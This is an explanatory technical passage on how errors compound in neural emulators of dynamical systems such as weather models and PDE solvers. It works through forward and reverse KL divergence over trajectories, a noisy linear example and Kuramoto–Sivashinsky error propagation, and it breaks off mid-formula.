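# Compounding Error in Learned Emulators of Dynamical Systems

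## What a learned emulator is and what it means for a rollout to drift

A learned emulator is a model, usually a neural network, that takes the current state of a system and predicts the state one step later. The state may be the wind and temperature at every point of a global grid, the velocity field of a fluid or the joint angles of a robot. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This process is called a rollout, and its number of steps is the horizon, T. Every prediction has a small error, and every later prediction starts from a state that already contains the earlier errors, so the errors compound. How fast they compound depends on the system, the emulator and what one chooses to measure.

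*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026) describes the usual way to train an emulator of a system that obeys partial differential equations, which relate changes in time to changes in space. A numerical solver, a program that steps the equations forward on a grid, produces a trajectory u₀, u₁, u₂, … from each of many random initial states. Researchers often discard the opening stretch, so that only typical behaviour remains, and cut the rest into pairs of successive states. They then adjust the network f to minimise the average squared difference between f(uₙ) and uₙ₊₁, an objective that covers only one step at a time. To test the network, they apply f n times, using each output as the next input, and measure the distance to the solver's state after n steps from the same start. This distance is the rollout error, whereas the one-step error is the error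 of a single prediction from a correct state.

The "true" process in such a comparison is often itself an approximation. Köhler shows that, for a simple diffusion equation, an emulator with a favourable built-in structure can be closer to the exact solution at some wavelengths than the solver that generated its training data is.

People accept the risk of compounding error because solvers need so much computation. A single run can take millions of solver steps (*When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, 2026), and an engineer optimising a design may need thousands of runs. A network replaces each step with a fixed amount of fast arithmetic, and it can also take longer time steps. Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, train on snapshots further apart than the solver's time step. Weather centres already use such networks operationally. ECMWF (2025), the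 European weather centre, reports that its AI ensemble of 51 forecasts runs over 10 times faster than its physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. According to TechSpot, the AI model of the US agency NOAA makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing resources of its conventional counterpart.

Those ratios are imperfect comparisons because the ECMWF emulator works on a 31 km grid while the physics-based ensemble works on a 9 km grid, and NOAA's figures exclude the energy used in training. More generally, Köhler points out that a speed comparison depends on the fidelity of the baseline solver. Still, emulators take so little compute to run that they have uses beyond the daily forecast. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, lists model calibration, filling in scenarios between compute-intensive simulations, and larger ensembles.

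### Kernels, trajectories and chaos

A toy climate with two states, wet and dry, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.8.

The transition kernel, Q, is the probability distribution of the next state given the present one. For example, tomorrow's weather might match today's, wet or dry, with probability 0.8 and differ with probability 0.2. The emulator's kernel is Q̂. The trajectory law is the joint distribution of all the states in a run of T steps. If the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry, the sequence wet, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. The invariant measure, μ, is the distribution over states that the process settles into and then keeps, which here is half wet and half dry whatever the weather on the first day. The emulator's invariant measure, if it has one, is μ̂. Pedersen and colleagues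 use this probabilistic description even for deterministic equations, because uncertain starting conditions, finite grids and chaos all make the next state uncertain in practice.

A system is chaotic when small differences between states grow exponentially while the states stay within bounds. An example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole part". Two numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by a millionth are unrelated after about twenty applications. The Lyapunov time is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. For the doubling rule, it is 1.44 steps.

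### KL divergence and least squares

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two, with the average taken under the first:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose an emulator of the toy climate ignores today's weather and tosses a fair coin. After a wet day the truth is (0.8, 0.2) and the emulator gives (0.5, 0.5), so

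KL(true, learned) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

Each day of real weather therefore gives an observer an average of 0.193 nats of evidence that the coin did not produce it. After a month, the typical odds against the coin exceed 300 to 1.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The forward KL, KL(true, learned), averages over what really happens. The reverse KL, KL(learned, true), averages over what the emulator generates, and in this example it is 0.223 nats. The two can differ by far more than they do here, since the forward KL is infinite if the emulator gives zero probability to something that does happen, and the reverse KL is infinite if the emulator generates something that never happens.

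Training by least squares looks like a different matter, since it involves distances and no probabilities. Pedersen and colleagues recall why the two coincide. Let Φ(x) be the network's prediction from state x, and read it as the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel with a fixed standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The negative log-likelihood of the observed next state x′ is then

−ln Q̂(x′ | x) = ‖x′ − Φ(x)‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) ln(2πσ²).

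The last term does not depend on the network, so minimising the sum of squared errors over all training pairs maximises the likelihood of the data. Maximising likelihood also minimises the forward KL, because the average negative log-likelihood under the true process equals that KL plus a constant that depends only on that process. Training on squared error therefore in effect trains the network to make KL(Q, Q̂) small on the states in its training set.

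If the true kernel is also Gaussian with the same σ, the one-step KL divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². For a prediction that is off by 0.1, the KL is 0.02 nats when σ is 0.5 and 2 nats when σ is 0.05. For any fixed nonzero error, it goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, so the KL is of little use for comparing two deterministic maps. The Gaussian form can also be wrong. If a ball on a ridge rolls either left or right, the best single Gaussian has its centre on the ridge, where the ball never ends up. This is a case of misspecification, meaning that no model in the class equals the true process.

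### Three things that can drift

Parthipan, Anand and colleagues (2024) observe in *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* that the field has no standard definition of error accumulation. "The rollout drifts" may mean that the rollout error grows, that the KL divergence between the true and emulated trajectory distributions grows, or that the emulator's long-run statistics differ from the true ones.

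Rollout error is measured along a single path, where one-step errors may simply add up or each step may amplify the error it inherits. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) work out how this depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of a map's responses to small changes in its input. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* reports an emulator with a one-step error of 0.4% on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard one-dimensional model of chaos in space and time. Its normalised rollout error passed 0.5 within four steps, whereas simple addition would have given 0.016. A smaller one-step error doesn't guarantee a better rollout either. In tests on the same equation, *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (2026) found that the architecture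 with the best baseline accuracy degraded most over a rollout.

In a chaotic system, even an excellent emulator eventually diverges from the true trajectory. The rollout error then levels off, because the distance between two bounded states is limited. *Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (2026) reports that Kuramoto–Sivashinsky emulators tracked the true trajectory for about 1.4 to 2 Lyapunov times, depending on the error threshold, and remained bounded after 200 Lyapunov times.

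The KL divergence between trajectory laws compares distributions over whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of one-step probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each step adds a contribution. Once the process has settled into its invariant measure, the total grows in proportion to T. The total never decreases as T grows, because a longer trajectory includes the shorter one and so provides at least as much evidence for telling the two laws apart. From here on, "linear growth" without a named quantity means linear growth of the forward KL between trajectory laws.

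Parthipan and colleagues use a different KL divergence, which compares forecasts at a single lead time without considering the path in between. They compare the emulator with a second model that predicts that lead time directly, without feeding anything back. On Lorenz 63, a three-variable model of convection, the divergence was high at steps 26 and 93 and low again by step 250. By then, chaos had made both models' forecasts independent of the starting state, so the divergence reflected only differences in their long-run behaviour.

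Long-run statistics are averages under μ and μ̂, such as the share of wet days or the energy of a flow at each wavelength. They do not describe a particular path or its likelihood. In *Modelisation of chaotic systems with a latent Stochastic Differential Equation* (2026), 60 random rollouts from each Kuramoto–Sivashinsky starting state separated from the true solution and from one another, but they stayed physically plausible, and the true solution stayed within three standard deviations of their mean.

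Four emulators of the toy climate show how weakly the three measures are related. The true share of wet days is 0.50, and each emulator's random draws are independent of those of the true process.

| Emulator | Chance that emulated and true weather differ, late in a run | Forward KL per day (nats) | Long-run share of wet days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy of the true kernel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
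| Fair coin every day | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.50 |
| Correct after dry days, fair coin after wet days | 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.29 |
| Exact copy, but with a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of sticking for good at a meaningless value | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

The exact copy has no model error, yet its rollout error grows from zero on the first day until the two runs agree only half the time. The fair coin has the largest KL of the four but still gets the share of wet days right, although its wet spells last two days on average instead of five. The emulator that sticks is nearly perfect by forward KL, accumulating 1 nat in 1,000 days against 193 for the coin. By day 1,000, 63% of its runs have stuck, and eventually all of them do. Its reverse KL is infinite because the meaningless value it sticks at never occurs in the true climate. A trajectory KL of exactly zero would force the long-run statistics to agree, but with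 any KL above zero, however small the daily amount, they can be badly wrong.

The choice of summary statistic can also hide runs that blow up. Parthipan and colleagues used a random walk as a deliberately bad emulator of Lorenz 96, a simple model of the atmosphere made up of a ring of interacting variables. A growing number of individual runs diverged, but their high and low values cancelled in the ensemble average, so the root-mean-square error of that average barely reflected the divergence.

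The emulator that sticks also illustrates a weakness of one-step training. In this kind of training, which researchers who work on sequence models call teacher forcing, each prediction starts from the true history and never from the model's own output. The training set therefore covers only states that the true process visits, and training doesn't directly constrain the emulator's behaviour on any other state. In a rollout, small errors push the state towards that uncovered region, where errors tend to be larger and push it further out. The difference between the states in the training set and those in the rollout is called distribution shift, and work on language models calls the resulting mismatch exposure bias. Pedersen and colleagues express it through the two directions of KL. The long-run rate of the forward KL averages the one-step divergence over μ, which the training data represent,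 while the rate of the reverse KL averages over μ̂, for which there are no training data.

Seven cases develop these ideas further. The first is a noisy linear process, simple enough that every quantity can be computed by hand, including the KL of a whole trajectory. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation introduces chaos, the Jacobian and the question of when rollout error grows linearly and when it explodes. Two-dimensional turbulence adds a rollout that leaves the training distribution and a method for bringing it back. Weather and climate use similar emulators, but weather emulators are tested on predicting the right path for ten days and climate emulators on producing the right statistics for ten years. In robot dynamics and interactive video, an agent chooses actions inside the emulator, so the states also depend on the agent. Imitation of an expert has the sharpest theory, with bounds on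 the total cost of errors that are quadratic in the horizon, linear in it or independent of it. In language models, the state is the text so far, and there is usually no single true continuation from which to measure a distance.

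## A noisy linear process: the KL accounting done by hand

In the toy climate of wet and dry days, the forward KL grew by the same amount every day. The same constant growth can be proved for any process that settles into an invariant measure. A process whose state is a single number illustrates this, because every quantity has a closed formula. In the example, the next state is 0.9 times the current one plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the emulator has the same form with the wrong coefficient.

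### From one-step kernels to whole trajectories

Suppose the true process and the emulator start from the same distribution of states, μ₀, and each runs for T steps. The next state depends only on the present one, so the true trajectory law, π, is a product of one-step kernels:

π(x₀, …, x_T) = μ₀(x₀) Q(x₁ | x₀) Q(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ Q(x_T | x_{T−1})

The emulator's trajectory law, π̂, has the same form with Q̂ in place of Q. In the ratio of the two laws μ₀ cancels, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over the steps t = 0, …, T − 1:

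ln [π / π̂] = Σₜ ln [Q(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ) / Q̂(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)]

The forward KL is the average of this sum over true trajectories. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each step can be treated separately. The term for step t involves only xₜ and xₜ₊₁. Hold xₜ fixed and average over xₜ₊₁ first. In a true trajectory xₜ₊₁ comes from Q(· | xₜ), so this inner average is, by definition, the one-step KL at xₜ. There remains the average over xₜ, whose distribution in the true process is μₜ. Writing E for an average over the states named in its subscript, the result is

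KL(π, π̂) = Σₜ E_{x∼μₜ} KL(Q(· | x), Q̂(· | x)).

This is the identity that Pedersen and colleagues use. If the process is ergodic, meaning that it settles into a single invariant measure μ from any start, then μₜ approaches μ and the terms approach a constant:

ε = E_{x∼μ} KL(Q(· | x), Q̂(· | x)), and KL(π, π̂) ≈ Tε.

The result is much older than learned emulators. *A Relative Entropy Rate Method for Path Space Sensitivity Analysis* (Pantazis and Katsoulakis, 2012) proves it for two processes that each start from their own invariant measure. For these processes, the total is Tε plus KL(μ, μ̂), which does not grow with T. *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2015) lets the model start from any distribution and credits the first proof to Shannon.

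The emulator's test loss, measured as a negative log-likelihood, is ε plus a constant. *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals* (Du and Chen, 2026) identifies this constant as the entropy of the true process. *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models* (2025) applies the same decomposition to a learned generator of random paths, after checking that the generator's density is positive almost everywhere, since zeros could make the KL infinite.

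Additivity is useful because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, which bounds the distance between two points by the sum of the distances through a third. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) presents the sum over steps as the substitute. The sum also bounds the KL between the two distributions of the final state x_T, since that cannot exceed the KL between the whole trajectories.

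### Swapping the two laws

For the reverse KL, let the emulator generate the trajectories and exchange Q and Q̂. The same steps give

KL(π̂, π) = Σₜ E_{x∼μ̂ₜ} KL(Q̂(· | x), Q(· | x)),

where μ̂ₜ is the distribution of the emulator's state after t steps of its own rollout. If the emulator settles into an invariant measure μ̂, this sum also grows linearly in the end, at a rate averaged over μ̂. If it never settles, the terms of the sum can keep growing.

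Both identities have a version in continuous time, which follows from Girsanov's theorem, a result about random processes with the same noise and different drift (the deterministic part of the motion). Let the true drift be f, the learned drift g, and the noise variance σ² per unit of time. Over a short interval h, both next states are Gaussian with variance σ²h, and their centres differ by h(f − g). The one-step KL is therefore

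h² ‖f − g‖² / (2σ²h) = h ‖f − g‖² / (2σ²).

Halving h halves each step's contribution and doubles the number of steps, so the total does not depend on h. As h goes to zero, the forward KL becomes 1/(2σ²) times the squared drift difference, averaged over true paths and integrated over time. *The Advective Fisher-Rao Geometry of Deterministic Measure Transport* (2026) gives this formula, and *Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) includes a short derivation. The formula requires both processes to have the same noise strength. Otherwise, each step contributes a fixed amount of KL however small h is, and the total diverges as h shrinks.

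### A coefficient of 0.95 instead of 0.9

The true process is x′ = 0.9x + noise, where the noise has variance 1. Its invariant measure is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. Another step leaves the variance unchanged, so v = 0.81v + 1 and v = 1/0.19 = 5.26. An emulator with coefficient 0.95 and the same noise has a long-run variance of 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26, almost twice as large.

At a state x the two predictions differ by 0.05x, so the one-step KL is half the square of that, 0.00125x². It is the same in both directions, so the forward and reverse rates differ only in the states over which one averages:

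forward: 0.00125 × 5.26 = 0.0066 nats per step

reverse, in the long run: 0.00125 × 10.26 = 0.0128 nats per step

In an ordinary one-step test, this emulator looks good. Its mean squared error is 1.013, against 1.000 for the exact coefficient.

The KL between the two invariant measures is also small. For two centred Gaussians with variance ratio r, it is ½(r − 1 − ln r), which gives 0.09 nats for r = 5.26/10.26 = 0.513. A single state from late in a run therefore supplies only 0.09 nats of evidence on average. The trajectory KL passes that figure after 14 steps and reaches 6.6 nats after 1,000. The extra evidence comes from the order of the states, because neighbouring states have a correlation of 0.9 in the true process and 0.95 in the emulator.

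The two directions differ much more for other learned coefficients. In the rollout of an emulator with coefficient b, the variance follows v̂ₜ₊₁ = b²v̂ₜ + 1, and the one-step KL at a state x is (b − 0.9)²x²/2. The table gives the totals when both processes start from the true invariant measure.

| Learned coefficient | Variance of the emulator's state in the long run | Forward KL, 100 steps (nats) | Forward KL, 1,000 steps | Reverse KL, 100 steps | Reverse KL, 1,000 steps |
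| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 3.60 | 0.66 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 0.66 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 12.8 |
| 1.00 | grows by 1 per step | 2.6 | 26 | 27 | 2,524 |
| 1.01 | grows exponentially | 3.2 | 32 | 74 | 7.3 billion |

With coefficient 1, the emulator is a random walk and has no invariant measure. Its variance after t steps is 5.26 + t, so the reverse KL over T steps is 0.005 times the sum of these variances, or roughly 0.0025T². By step 1,000, a typical emulated state is about 32 from zero, which is 14 standard deviations of the true process. The forward KL grows by 0.0263 nats per step, because it is averaged over states of the true process, which stay within their usual range. With a coefficient above 1, the emulator's variance and the reverse KL grow exponentially, while the forward KL still grows linearly.

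Feedback can also reduce error. The coefficients 0.85 and 0.95 are equally far from the true coefficient and have the same forward KL, but an emulator with 0.85 pulls its state towards zero too strongly. Its rollout therefore stays closer to zero, where its predictions are more accurate, and its reverse KL is smaller than its forward KL.

The forward and reverse rates nearly agree for small errors. Pantazis and Katsoulakis show that they differ only by third-order terms in the parameter error, whereas the rates themselves are second-order. The reverse rate is 5% above the forward rate when the learned coefficient is 0.905, and 95% above it when the coefficient is 0.95.

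The closer the true process is to instability, and so the longer its memory, the more accurate the learned coefficient must be. Du and Chen analyse the same kind of process with its variance scaled to 1 and locate the stability boundary where the emulator's coefficient reaches 1, so that the error equals one minus the true coefficient. If the true coefficient is 0.99 and the learned one is 1, the forward rate is only 0.0025 nats per step, less than half the rate in the main example, yet the emulator's variance grows without limit. The test loss therefore gives little warning of the instability.

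Du and Chen also point out that the one-step KL depends on the square of a small coefficient error, while the long-run variance depends on the error itself. Reducing the coefficient error from 0.05 to 0.005 divides the forward rate by 100 but lowers the excess variance only from 95% to 5%. Each further tenfold cut in the coefficient error reduces the test loss a hundredfold but the error in the long-run statistics only about tenfold.

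The same researchers found a similar gap in trained models of Lorenz 63, the three-variable convection model. An unconstrained neural network was the better emulator by forward KL, beating their constrained models by 0.83 to 0.99 nats per dimension in log-likelihood on held-out pairs. But over rollouts of 100,000 steps, every run of the constrained models remained finite, while 14% to 94% of the unconstrained network's runs did, depending on the model.

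### Linear growth without feedback

Every term of the forward KL starts from a true state, so one could compute the forward KL of a 1,000-step run using held-out pairs of successive states from unrelated trajectories, without ever feeding the emulator its own output. The forward KL grows linearly because each step of true data adds a similar amount of evidence against the emulator, not because errors build on one another.

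Pantazis and Katsoulakis mention a special case in which successive states are independent draws from the invariant measure. The KL rate is then the KL between the two invariant measures. For example, if one source produces independent Gaussian numbers with variance 5.26 and another produces them with variance 10.26, the forward KL between two lists of T numbers is 0.09T nats. It grows linearly even though no number in either list influences the next.

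*Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (Liu, Zanna and Bruna, 2026) gives a different explanation, citing Pedersen and colleagues. It says that small errors in the conditioning state (the state fed back into the emulator) accumulate during a rollout and cause the distribution to drift, which "underlies the linear growth of pathwise KL divergence". The errors do accumulate, but this does not explain the linear law. The conditioning state contains no error in the forward direction, and although it does in the reverse direction, growth there is linear only once the drift has ended or if it never took place. With coefficient 0.95, the reverse KL grows by 0.0066 nats in the first step and by nearly 0.0128 nats per step later on, with the gap to that later rate halving about every seven steps. Growth is faster than linear during the drift, and with coefficient 1 it remains faster than linear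 because the drift never ends.

The rest of Liu and colleagues' analysis does not depend on this explanation. They separate a conditional approximation error, which averages the one-step divergence over μ, from an out-of-distribution error, which compares μ with μ̂. With KL as the divergence, the first is the forward rate (0.0066 nats in the example) and the second is the KL between the invariant measures (0.09 nats). They argue that any approximate emulator must trade one error against the other, because weakening its dependence on the previous state keeps the rollout closer to the invariant measure but makes each step less accurate.

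Two further emulators of the linear process show what such a trade can cost:

- Keep the coefficient 0.95 but reduce the noise variance to 0.513. The long-run variance is then exactly 5.26, and the out-of-distribution error is zero. The forward rate rises to 0.154 nats per step, 23 times the rate with the correct noise.
- Ignore the previous state and draw each new one from μ. The long-run distribution is again exact, but the forward rate is ½ ln 5.26 = 0.83 nats per step.

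The first of these follows a construction Du and Chen use, which varies the coefficient and the noise together to keep the variance from drifting. The reverse KL of such an emulator grows linearly from the first step.

Still, the trade-off does not apply to every emulator. Moving the coefficient from 0.95 towards 0.9 with the correct noise reduces both errors. If training cannot reach the true kernel, for instance because the model is misspecified, one has to choose which error to accept. This choice arises in practice for Pedersen and colleagues' emulators of turbulent flow, which do not match the true dynamics after training.

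### How much Tε nats amounts to

Suppose an observer who knows both kernels is given a trajectory of the true process and must decide which kernel produced it. As in the toy climate, the KL is the average evidence for the true process. After 304 steps of the main example, this average is 2 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the true process. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 nats, so some still give evidence for the emulator. After 1,000 steps, the average is 6.6 nats, or odds of about 700 to 1.

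Pinsker's inequality turns KL into a statement about probabilities. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to any one event, and

TV(π, π̂) ≤ √(KL(π, π̂) / 2) ≈ √(Tε / 2).

For example, the event might be "the state exceeds 8 at some point in the run". After 76 steps the bound is 0.5, so the emulator's probability for any such event is within 0.5 of the true one. The bound reaches 1 at 304 steps, when Tε = 2. It gives no information from then on, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead bounds TV by √(1 − e^(−KL)), which stays below 1 for any finite KL, but at 304 steps it gives 0.93, which is hardly more useful.

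The bound can be empty in this way even when the emulator is very good. With a learned coefficient of 0.901, the long-run variance is within 1% of the truth and ε is about 0.0000026 nats, but Tε still reaches 2 after 760,000 steps. Over a long enough run, an observer can detect any fixed error with near certainty, including errors that no user would care about.

Averages over a run are easier to guarantee. Dupuis and colleagues show that, for small ε and long runs, the expected average of a bounded quantity along the trajectory differs between the true process and the emulator by at most about √(2ετ), which does not depend on T. Here τ is the integrated autocorrelation, which is the variance of the quantity in the emulator's stationary run plus twice the sum of its covariances with itself at all later steps. It is large for quantities whose fluctuations persist.

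For instance, the true process spends 19% of its time more than 3 away from zero, and the emulator with coefficient 0.95 spends 35%, a difference of 0.16. For this quantity τ is at most 4.4, so the bound is about 0.24, whether the run lasts a thousand steps or a million. The bound does depend on the emulator's own rollout through τ. An emulator with very long memory can have a large τ, which makes the bound weak even when ε is small.

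These bounds apply to probabilities and averages. Bounding the loss an agent incurs when it acts on learned predictions requires further assumptions, which are part of imitation learning theory.

### The Markov property, ergodicity and noise

The derivation assumed the Markov property, that the next state depends only on the present one. Without it, the total KL is still a sum of one-step terms, but each term compares the two predictions given the whole history. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states both forms of this rule, citing Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory. *VeriCache* (2026) uses the general form to compare a language model with a version of it that works from a compressed record of the text so far. Even without the Markov property, if the average one-step KL is at least ε at every step, the KL over T steps is at least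 εT.

For emulators, the practical difficulty is usually an incomplete state. Du and Chen note that a single camera image may not contain enough information to make the process Markov because, for example, it does not show how fast things are moving. The sum must then run over histories of images. An observer who sees only part of a trajectory also collects less evidence. In the linear example, recording every tenth state yields 0.053 nats per recorded state, while recording every state yields 0.066 nats over the same ten steps.

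The forward terms settle to a constant because the true process is ergodic. Before the process settles, the KL still adds up, but at a rate that changes with time. *Pathwise Sensitivity Analysis in Transient Regimes* (2015) calls this rate the instantaneous relative entropy and shows that it tends to the long-run rate where a limit exists. If the linear process starts at x = 20, far outside its normal range, the first step contributes 0.5 nats. The unusual start adds 2.6 nats in total, as much as 395 ordinary steps, and after that the growth is linear as before. Pantazis and Katsoulakis also cover processes whose kernel varies periodically, including annual climate models, for which the rate is an average over one period.

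The forward KL no longer grows linearly when the true process never settles. Suppose we swap the two processes, so that the truth is the random walk and the emulator is the process with coefficient 0.9. The forward KL over 1,000 steps is then 2,524 nats and grows quadratically, because the true states spread further and further from zero. The emulator does not have to be ergodic for the forward KL to grow linearly, as the last two rows of the table show.

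Noise is the most delicate of the three assumptions, because the one-step KL for an error of fixed size is proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in each step. For the linear process, the KL rate is still (b − 0.9)²/(2 × 0.19) at any σ, because the states are made entirely of accumulated noise, and weaker noise shrinks both the states and the emulator's errors. In a chaotic system, the dynamics keep the states spread out even without noise, so the errors keep their size as σ shrinks, and the KL rate grows as 1/σ².

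Emulators of fluids and weather are close to this limit. Pedersen and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 at each step of their emulator. If the true kernel had the same noise, an error of 0.001 in a single coordinate would contribute 5,000 nats in one step. A deterministic solver's kernel places all its probability on one state. A Gaussian emulator gives any single state probability zero, so the forward KL is infinite however accurate the emulator is. The size of Tε for such a system therefore depends on the choice of σ as well as the quality of the emulator.

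Leaving the noise out of the rollout does not solve the problem if the true process is noisy. In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested generative models on simulated molecules and on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of this linear example. They explain that a model trained on squared error learns the average next state, and that its trajectories vary too little if it outputs only that average. In the linear example, the output of such an emulator would fall from 5 to 0.6 after 20 steps and to 0.03 after 50, even with the exact coefficient 0.9, while the true process keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 2.3. Adding a random draw of the right variance at each step restores the missing variation, so Huang and colleagues limit their criticism to models that output a single value.

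In the deterministic limit, the KL multiplied by σ² stays finite and equals half the sum of the squared one-step errors along the true trajectory. This sum again grows in proportion to T and involves no feedback. Rollout error can behave differently. Suppose neither process has noise, the true map is x′ = 0.9x, the learned map is x′ = 0.95x, and both start at 1. Their KL is infinite after one step, but the distance between their states rises to 0.26 at step 13 and then shrinks towards zero, because both maps pull every state towards zero.

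## The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation: when state error grows linearly and when it explodes

Whereas the noiseless maps x′ = 0.9x and x′ = 0.95x pull every state towards zero, a chaotic system pushes nearby states apart. The standard small test case is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which Yoshiki Kuramoto and Gregory Sivashinsky derived independently in the 1970s to describe chemical waves and flame fronts. It governs a quantity u that varies around a ring:

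∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

The two linear terms make a wave of wavenumber k (2π divided by the wavelength) grow at the rate k² − k⁴. Waves longer than 2π therefore grow, and shorter ones decay. Growth is fastest at a wavelength of about 9, where the rate is 0.25 per unit time. The nonlinear term passes energy from the long waves to the short ones, which keeps the solution bounded. On a long enough ring, humps merge and reappear in an irregular pattern that never repeats.

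Solving the equation takes only a few hundred grid points, so researchers can train dozens of emulators on it and run the solver alongside them. Bangera and Gupta, in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, use a ring of length 60 and steps of 0.25 time units, and measure a Lyapunov time of 57 steps. Ainslie and colleagues use a ring of length 100 and steps of 0.001. They report that small errors grow at a rate on the order of 0.1 per unit time, so the Lyapunov time in their experiments is very roughly 10,000 steps.

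### How one-step errors travel

Let S be the solver's one-step map and f the emulator, both started from the same state. After n steps the true state is uₙ and the emulated state is uₙ + eₙ, so eₙ is the rollout error, written as a vector. One more step gives

eₙ₊₁ = f(uₙ + eₙ) − S(uₙ) = [f(uₙ + eₙ) − f(uₙ)] + [f(uₙ) − S(uₙ)].

The last bracket is the one-step error at a true state, which training minimises. Call it εₙ. (In the linear example ε was a KL rate, whereas here it is a difference between states.) The other bracket is the old error after the emulator has carried it forward. For small errors it equals the emulator's Jacobian at uₙ, Jₙ, times eₙ, so

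eₙ₊₁ ≈ Jₙeₙ + εₙ.

Because e₀ = 0, the error after three steps is e₃ ≈ ε₂ + J₂ε₁ + J₂J₁ε₀. The newest one-step error is added unchanged, while each older one is multiplied by the Jacobian of every later step.

Ainslie and colleagues reduce this to two numbers by assuming that every one-step error has the same size ε and that every Jacobian multiplies the accumulated error by the same factor a. The sum is then a geometric series:

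e(k) = ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = ε(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1)

| Factor a per step | Error after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 8.0ε | 20ε | 20ε |
| 1.0002 | 10ε | 101ε | 1,107ε |
| 1.05 | 12.6ε | 2,610ε | 3 × 10²² ε |

With a = 0.95, each step removes 5% of the accumulated error and adds ε, so the error levels off at 20ε. With a = 1.0002, the error is almost exactly the sum of the one-step errors for the first few hundred steps. It does grow exponentially, but repeated multiplication by a takes 5,000 steps to reach a factor of e, compared with 20 steps for a = 1.05. If the one-step error is 0.1% of the size of a typical state, the rollout error for a = 1.05 passes 50% after 67 steps. The later entries in that row have no physical meaning because the actual error levels off. The three emulators would be hard to distinguish in a ten-step test.

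In practice, the Jacobian is a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. The natural candidate for a is the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue, |λmax|, but an error grows at that rate only if it points along the corresponding eigenvector. Some matrices can also amplify an error for several steps even though all their eigenvalues have magnitude below 1.

### A stability condition for latent models

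The geometric law assumes that errors are small and aligned, but a cruder bound needs neither assumption. Let L be the emulator's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two states, and suppose that the one-step error never exceeds ε. The triangle inequality then gives e(k + 1) ≤ L e(k) + ε, so e(k) is at most ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), or kε if L = 1.

*SJEPA* (2026) and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) prove this bound for latent models, which compress the state into another representation and step that representation forward. *Stable by Construction* (Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh, 2026) extends it to fluid emulators that encode the initial state once, run in the latent space and decode each result. The error of the decoded forecast is at most the decoder's Lipschitz constant times the accumulated latent error, plus a reconstruction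 error that does not accumulate. The bound levels off if the latent map's Lipschitz constant is below 1, grows linearly if it is exactly 1, and grows geometrically if it is above 1.

In their analysis, part of the latent one-step error comes from the KL divergence between the encoded next state and the model's predicted distribution for it. This part is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so training that cuts the divergence by a factor of four only halves this part of the error.

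A Lipschitz constant below 1 suits a flow that loses energy and settles down, but it rules out chaos. Under such a map, any two latent states move closer at every step, so forecasts from all starting states converge, whereas nearby solutions of a chaotic equation separate. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary for forecasts to stay bounded. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky solver can increase the distance between two states, yet its solutions stay bounded because the nonlinear terms stop the growth. A Lipschitz constant doesn't show where this happens, because it describes only the worst pair of states.

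### Predicting the next state or its rate of change

Ainslie and colleagues trained 29 emulators on 150,000 snapshots of the equation's solutions and ran each for 100,000 steps from a new starting state. Some were fully connected networks (MLPs) and others were Fourier neural operators (FNOs), which process the state as a sum of waves.

Two of the 29, one MLP and one FNO, predict the next state directly. In the other 27 the network N estimates the rate of change of the state, and a numerical integrator turns that estimate into a step:

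f(u) = u + Δt H[N(u)]

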